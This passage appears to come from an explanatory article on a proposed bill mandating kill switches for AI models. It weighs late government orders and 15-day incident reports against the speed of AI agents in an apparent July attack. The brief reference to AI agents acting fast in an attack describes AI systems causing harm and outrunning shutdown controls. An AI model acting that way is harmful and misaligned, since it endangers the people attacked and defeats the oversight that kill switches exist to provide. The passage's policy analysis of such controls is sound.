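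A government order would also come late. The department could issue one only after an incident, and a company could take 15 days to report it. The agents in July moved much faster. Nathaniel Moran, the bill's other sponsor, had already introduced a separate incident-reporting bill in June, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Faster reports could help the government prevent a second attack, but the company would have to use the switch itself to stop the first.
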